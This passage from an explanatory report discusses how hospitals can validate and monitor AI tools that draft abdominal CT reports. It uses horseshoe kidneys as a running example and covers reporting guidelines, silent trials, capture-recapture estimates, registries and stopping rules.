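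A hospital that buys a finished product cannot separate the training scans from the test scans itself, so it should ask the developer whether any of the training scans came from its archive. Scans made after the developer finished training the model are the safest to test on, but at 40 horseshoe kidneys a year, collecting 59 new cases would take about 18 months. As a compromise, the hospital can use older cases for most of the test, report the new ones separately, and treat a clearly lower score on the new ones as a warning.

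The hospital can also cause leakage itself by rewriting the prompt every time the tool misses a case and then testing the new prompt on the same patients. The prompt will end up fitted to those patients. The hospital should use one group of cases to adjust the prompt and keep the others for a single final test.

### What other studies validated, and what to report

Few published studies of anatomical variants meet these standards. The September 2026 review by Mahgoub and colleagues covers 14 main studies, nine of which tested software that identifies variants on clinical scans. Only three of the nine used data from more than one institution, and one of those was a pilot with 27 patients. Most of the nine did not report whether the software's probabilities were accurate, and none concerned kidneys or ureters.

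The review is, by its own account, not exhaustive, and the knee artery study is not among the 14. But it gives no reason to assume that a result from one hospital will hold in another. A program that classified the shape of root canals scored from 0.80 to 0.95 across four outside datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Radiology software in general has the same difficulty. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data.

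The hospital or developer can write up its test using STARD-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of how accurately AI diagnoses disease. *Nature Medicine* published it in September 2025 (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, EQUATOR Network, 2025). More than 240 people helped develop it. Kachmar and colleagues explain that under the guideline, researchers should report where the data came from, how they divided it, which version of the model they used and under what conditions they ran it. Researchers should also report how they converted the model's output into a diagnostic decision, which for a drafting tool means the rule for scoring the text.

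A study can follow the STARD-AI guideline and still be unable to answer questions about rare anatomy. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* followed it and collected the first 1,000 consecutive chest X-rays from each of three areas of Glasgow's health service. Consecutive sampling represents ordinary patients well, but 3,000 consecutive abdominal CT scans would contain only about six horseshoe kidneys. Reporting a biased selection of cases in full also doesn't remove the bias. Kachmar and colleagues therefore recommend judging the risk of bias separately, with a tool such as QUADAS-3. Reviewers apply QUADAS-3 to each accuracy figure rather than to the study as a whole, so the figure for horseshoe kidneys would get its own assessment.

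General chatbots raise two problems that Kachmar and colleagues say their own framework does not solve. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a test image was in the training data, and the company can change the model without changing the product's name. The hospital should record the exact model version, date, prompt and settings, and run each case several times to see whether the answer changes. It should also keep its cases private, because published cases may end up in the training data of later models, and the hospital could then no longer rely on them to repeat the test after an update.

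## Gathering evidence while the tool is in use

A tool that reads horseshoe kidneys well on archived scans can still fail on new patients, because live scans may reach it in a different format and radiologists may accept its mistakes. A hospital therefore needs to keep collecting evidence after the first test. At least one company now has approval to sell a tool like the one in the running example, which drafts reports on abdominal CT scans. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced EU certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and helps draft the report. The company says it tested each finding separately against criteria set in advance, but its announcement does not mention anatomical variants.

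### Three stages of use

The hospital can start with silent running, in which the tool drafts a report on every live scan but the treating clinicians never see the drafts. Next comes limited use, in which a few radiologists edit and sign the drafts, and a second radiologist checks every scan. In wider use, all the radiologists can then use the drafts, and the hospital checks only some of the scans.

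*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes a similar sequence for radiology, from tests on local data through limited and full deployment to continued surveillance. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that there is no formal guidance on running a silent trial and little direct evidence on how organisations monitor or retire models in practice. The hospital has to set its own conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The table gives an example.

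| Stage | Who reviews | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A radiologist compares each draft with the signed report and looks at the scan if they differ | The tool runs on nearly all eligible scans, raises no more false alarms than in the earlier test, and still finds archived horseshoe kidneys sent through the live system |
| Limited use | A second radiologist reads every scan without seeing the draft | Radiologists correct most wrong drafts, and signed reports contain no more errors than before |
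| Wider use | A second radiologist reads a random sample, plus every scan done to plan kidney surgery | Use continues only while the tool stays within the stopping rules |

If the hospital scans 10,000 abdomens a year, three months of silent running will include only about five patients with a horseshoe kidney, so the first condition includes archived cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly recommends that testers try a tool on abnormal anatomy outside its training data before they move on from silent running.

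During silent running, the radiologist writes the report without seeing the tool's draft, so comparing the two can reveal mistakes in either. The hospital loses this advantage once radiologists see the drafts. Before silent running starts, the hospital should decide what to do if a draft is right and the signed report is wrong. The obvious answer is to correct the report and tell the patient's doctor, even though the tool is not yet in use.

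At every stage, the hospital should keep the images exactly as the tool received them, the model version, the prompt (including any referral note or earlier report), the draft, the radiologist's edits and the final report. If a surgeon discovers a bridge between the kidneys, the hospital can use these records to check whether the draft missed it or the radiologist deleted a correct sentence. The hospital also needs a way to link new findings to the original scan, possibly years later.

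Some hospitals already keep most of these records. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system installed at six Canadian institutions. It logs each model's inputs, outputs and version, the time, and what the clinician did with the result. It also records why a model did not run. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 attempts to run a model failed, all because the examination lacked the type of image the model needed. Without a record of these failures, a hospital could mistake a scan that the tool never read for one that it read as normal.

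### A silent trial on infants' kidneys

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model run silently at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. In the first test, on images set aside from its original dataset, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

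From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without telling the clinicians the results. The model flagged every kidney as blocked in 523 kidney examinations from 150 patients, and its score fell to 0.50.

The new patients were younger than the original ones, and the balance of left and right kidneys was different. The researchers therefore gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but its score rose only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations from 202 patients, in which it scored 0.91.

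Kwong and colleagues checked the final model by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postcode, but not by anatomical variant. They would have had little to analyse, since a group of 202 patients would probably not include anyone with a horseshoe kidney.

The failure in Toronto was easy to notice because the model flagged everyone, but a similar fault in a drafting tool could be much harder to spot. If a change of format made the images unreadable, the tool might write "two normal kidneys" for every patient and still be right about nearly all of them. Running archived images of horseshoe kidneys through the live system would reveal the fault.

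### Draft reports at Northwestern

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. Northwestern's 12-hospital health system introduced it gradually, by location and department. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 examinations. The study compared these with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the model.

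Reports took an average of 159.8 seconds with an AI draft and 189.2 seconds without one, a saving of 15.5%. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without.

These results are reassuring about ordinary errors, but the article gives no results for anatomical variants. Even if the examinations had been abdominal CT scans, the 400 reviewed reports that used drafts would have included, on average, less than one case of horseshoe kidney. Corrections are no better a measure, because radiologists issue them only after somebody notices an error. The study was also not randomised, so other changes between the two periods could have affected the results.

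The researchers also tested a second use of the model silently. For 11 weeks, a program searched the drafts for signs of an unexpected pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. It screened 97,651 examinations and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report. The program found 24 of the 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria for an urgent alert.

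Using the final report as the reference standard hides any pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that both the program and the radiologist missed. Some radiologists were already editing the model's drafts, so a draft could have influenced the report used to score it. Symptoms may soon reveal a missed pneumothorax, whereas a horseshoe kidney may cause none for decades.

In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports, and a senior radiologist reviewed and finalised each one. The average quality score was 4.37 with drafts and 4.11 without. This arrangement resembles the limited-use stage, except that the senior radiologist worked from a report that started as an AI draft. A reviewer who has not seen any of the draft's wording would be more likely to notice an omission.

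### Finding misses that leave no trace

When the software and the radiologist both miss a horseshoe kidney, the report contains no sign of the error, and clinician feedback is unlikely to reveal it. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the AI reports over 13 weeks. Of the 638 ratings, 140 were negative, including 41 for a missed finding and 19 for the wrong side or the wrong set of images. Kadoury and colleagues warn that the ratings are not a fair sample, because clinicians more often review cases that the software has flagged or that they disagree with. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI.

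The hospital has to look for these misses in other ways. Suppose signed reports miss 20% of horseshoe kidneys. At a prevalence of 1 in 500, that is one missed case per 2,500 scans, or four a year at a hospital that does 10,000 scans annually.

The least biased method is to have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the draft or the report. Every patient has the same chance of selection, so the result applies to all of them. But the radiologist would have to read 2,500 scans on average to find one missed case. Even if the radiologist checked only the lower ends of the kidneys, at one minute per scan, this would take about 42 hours.

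The hospital can save time by sampling some groups more heavily than others. For example, it could check every scan done to plan kidney surgery and a random 5% of the other scans. Each miss found in the 5% sample would represent about 20 misses among those other scans. The estimate would be unbiased but imprecise, because finding one more miss in that sample would add about 20 to the estimated total.

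With a separate variant detector, a radiologist needs to read far fewer scans. If the hospital ran one with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on its 10,000 scans, the detector would flag 18 of the 20 horseshoe kidneys and about 100 scans of ordinary kidneys. A radiologist would then check about 118 scans and find three or four of the four missed cases, which is about 33 scans per missed case instead of 2,500.

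In practice the advantage would probably be smaller, because the cases the drafting tool and radiologist missed may also be hard for the detector. If its developers labelled their training scans from old reports, they would have labelled some horseshoe kidneys as normal. The hospital should therefore check a small random sample of the scans the detector did not flag. Stanford HAI describes a related approach for software that detects bleeding in the brain, in which a separate group of models signals when confidence in the result is low. That approach was not designed to find anatomical variants.

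Comparing a patient's new report with earlier ones is a relatively inexpensive way to find missed variants. Joined kidneys stay joined unless a surgeon separates them, so a new report of two normal kidneys contradicts an old report of a horseshoe kidney. A program can search for such contradictions, and a radiologist can then check the scans. This method does not help patients who have no earlier scan or whose earlier report also missed the variant.

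Surgical records can provide the strongest evidence, and pathology records can help when a surgeon has removed kidney tissue. But both cover only patients who have an operation, often long after the scan and sometimes at another hospital. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that separate data systems may limit this kind of monitoring across organisations.

### Estimating the number missed by both sources

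Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a hospital's radiology reports identify 80 patients with a horseshoe kidney, its surgical records identify 50, and 40 patients are in both. The reports therefore identified 40 of the 50 surgical patients, or 80%. If they also identified 80% of all patients with a horseshoe kidney, the total is

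80 / 0.80 = (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different patients, so an estimated 10 are in neither. Even if the assumptions hold, the small numbers make this estimate uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 90 to 109.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, so a patient's presence in one does not affect the chance of being in the other. In this example, 40 of the 80 patients in the radiology reports (50%) also appear in the surgical records. If the lists are independent, the surgical records should also include 50% of the patients whose reports missed the horseshoe kidney. They include 10 such patients, so there would be 20 altogether, 10 of them in neither list.

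That assumption could easily be wrong. A report that mentions a horseshoe kidney may prompt a doctor to refer the patient to a urologist, who then operates. A large, blocked horseshoe kidney is also both easier to see on a scan and more likely to need surgery. Patients whose reports missed the variant would then appear in the surgical records less often than the others, and the estimate would be too low:

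| Patients missed by reports who appear in surgical records | All patients missed by reports | In neither list | Total with a horseshoe kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independence) | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 25% | 40 | 30 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 180 |

All three rows fit the observed counts of 80, 50 and 40, so the hospital cannot tell from those counts which is right. The estimate can also be too high. This happens if surgeons avoid operating on patients with a known horseshoe kidney, because the lists then overlap less. It also happens if the hospital fails to match a patient's records across the lists, for example because of a misspelled name.

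A third source, such as the random second readings, would let the hospital check some of these assumptions. Capture-recapture is best used as a warning that cases are missing, because it doesn't identify the missing patients or show whether the software caused the error. To check the software's role, the hospital has to look up the drafts. If the tool drafted reports for all 50 surgical patients before their operations, the share of those drafts that missed the horseshoe kidney is a direct estimate of the tool's miss rate in patients who need surgery.

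### Pooling cases in a registry

A hospital that does 10,000 scans a year sees about 20 horseshoe kidneys, so it would need about three years to collect the 59 cases used in the test before deployment. The developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Together, thirty such hospitals would see about 600 a year and reach 59 in about five weeks.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI that pools data on imaging AI. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* list the data hospitals submit as the AI result, the text of the radiology report, the patient's demographics and information about the scan. The list does not include the images themselves. A language model reads each report and checks, for example, whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain. The registry compares this answer with the AI result.

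Each hospital can see how often its radiologists and software agree, and how that rate compares with the national one, according to ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025). If disagreements increase, staff can trace the cases back to their own patients and look for the cause. This could reveal a sudden fault after a software update or a change of scanner.

ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it against the images. If the software and the radiologist both miss a horseshoe kidney, the registry would count the case as agreement. Draft reports make this problem worse, because when a radiologist accepts a wrong draft, the final report agrees with it. The registry accepts only final reports (ACR, *Assess AI Ingest Specification*, 2024), so it would not receive an impression the radiologist wrote before seeing the draft.

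ACR (2026) lists uses for the registry such as bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs, neck fractures and misplaced tubes, but none for anatomical variants. To measure errors on variants, a registry would also need the draft reports and a reference standard independent of the signed report, such as surgical findings or second readings.

Even without a better reference standard, a registry could count the reports that mention a horseshoe kidney before and after hospitals adopt a drafting tool. Suppose one hospital's count falls from 20 to 16 a year. Two such counts typically differ by about 6 by chance, so this fall is little evidence of a problem. If the total across 30 hospitals falls from 600 to 480, the drop is 120, compared with a typical chance difference of about 33. That would be good reason to suspect that radiologists were missing more cases, provided that the mix of patients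 had not changed. The registry would have to separate the results by product and version, because averaging across tools could hide a fault in one of them.

### Updates, restrictions and stopping

Before switching to a new model version, the hospital should run it on its private set of archived cases, then silently on live scans. Suppose the old version found 57 of 59 archived horseshoe kidneys and the new one finds 52, missing six that the old one found and catching one that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, there would be about a 6% chance of the new one missing at least six of the seven cases on which they differed. This is a good reason to delay the update and ask the developer for an explanation, although it is not conclusive.

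The hospital can do this only if the supplier announces updates in advance and lets it keep the old version during the test, so the contract should require both. The hospital should also retest after a change to the prompt, the scanner settings or the image format, because the trial in Toronto showed that a change outside the model can matter as much as a change to the model itself.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that specify what staff measure, when they review it, who must act and what happens next. A hospital that agrees on these points in advance does not have to argue about them after an injury. The ACR also advises practices to keep an inventory of AI versions and define rules for stopping a tool.

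Suppose the hospital identifies 20 patients with horseshoe kidneys a year and will accept a miss rate of 5% in drafts about them. It could stop the tool after three misses in a year. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would reach that limit in about 8% of years, and one with a rate of 25% in about 91%. The rule only works if the hospital looks for missed cases, because errors that no one notices don't count toward the limit.

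A single serious event should be enough to trigger a review, such as a surgeon finding a horseshoe kidney that both the draft and the signed report missed. During the review, the hospital could withhold drafts for scans done to plan surgery, or leave the sentence about the kidneys blank. On the PACS-AI platform, a model that breaches the limits for fairness between patient groups returns to silent testing, and staff go back to an earlier version if they cannot resolve the problem. Silent testing protects patients while the hospital continues to collect evidence.

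Stopping the tool does not correct reports that radiologists have already signed. The hospital should use its records to find patients whose reports came from the faulty version, then either run a variant detector on their scans or have a radiologist check the scans of the patients most likely to need surgery.

Staff should report near misses as well as injuries. A radiologist who changes "two normal kidneys" to "horseshoe kidney" in an AI draft has caught an error that could harm the next patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends regular reviews of such reports and of clusters of corrections, with extra reviews after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. A useful report includes the scan, model version, prompt, draft and signed text, and states separately whether the patient was harmed. The hospital should send the report to the developer, and to the regulator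 where the law requires it, but reports to the FDA cannot replace the hospital's own count of errors.

### Early clinical studies and randomised trials

Researchers can use DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, to write up the limited-use stage. It covers early clinical studies of AI decision support, in which a small number of clinicians use the tool on real patients. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how often they agreed with the tool, any changes made to the tool during the study, and errors that could have harmed patients. For the abdominal CT tool, they should describe each wrong draft about a variant, since there will be too few to calculate a reliable error rate.

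CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is the corresponding guideline for randomised trials. Under it, researchers should state which version of the AI they tested, how they selected and handled its input, how people used the output, and how they analysed its errors. A study can follow either STARD-AI or CONSORT-AI and still include too few horseshoe kidneys to support any conclusion about them.

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether drafts save time or change the number of common errors. The Northwestern study compared two periods, so its results may partly reflect differences between them other than the drafts. Random assignment would make the groups similar apart from chance differences. A trial could also compare ways of working, such as reading the scan before or after seeing the draft.

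Rare variants require a much larger trial. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of horseshoe kidneys without drafts and 20% with them. A trial would need about 200 patients with a horseshoe kidney in each group, or about 200,000 scans in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Someone would also have to find the horseshoe kidneys that the reports missed. A network of hospitals could perhaps do this, but the developer would probably update the model before the trial ended.

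Injuries are too rare for a trial to measure directly. If a drafting tool raised the rate of injury from one to two per million scans, a trial would need roughly 24 million patients in each group to detect the increase reliably. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive and suggests first using silent trials to measure an outcome closely linked to the one that matters. A wrong draft about a horseshoe kidney is one such outcome, but radiologists don't see the drafts in a silent trial, so it cannot show whether they would correct the error.

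To study that question, the hospital can return to the test in which radiologists read archived scans with or without drafts, and choose at random which scans come with a draft. This takes a few hundred readings instead of 200,000 live scans and puts no patients at risk. The result would be less certain than one from live practice, because radiologists may be more careful when they know they are in a study.

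### Who pays

Hospitals currently bear much of the cost of monitoring. ACR charges $1,500 to $12,500 to take part in Assess-AI, depending on the number of radiologists and sites, plus a one-time fee of $500 for organisations new to its registries. Hospitals also pay for data storage and staff time. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are difficult for health systems with limited resources.

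Some of the checks could be done in the time that drafts save. If each CT draft saved 29 seconds, as the X-ray drafts did at Northwestern, the hospital would save about 82 hours on 10,000 reports. A one-minute check of the kidneys on every scan would take 167 hours, about twice that. But checking 500 random scans would take about eight hours, and checking the 118 scans flagged by a variant detector would take about two.

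Developers could pay for other parts. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* proposes that developers track changes in a product's performance and stability while hospitals evaluate its safety in their own workflow. By the same logic, a developer could retest every new version on a shared set of rare-anatomy cases, which would cost far less than having each hospital collect its own. Hospitals would still have to link drafts to surgical findings, since the developer does not have the patients' records. A contract could require the developer to pay for that work too, since the developer would benefit from the results.
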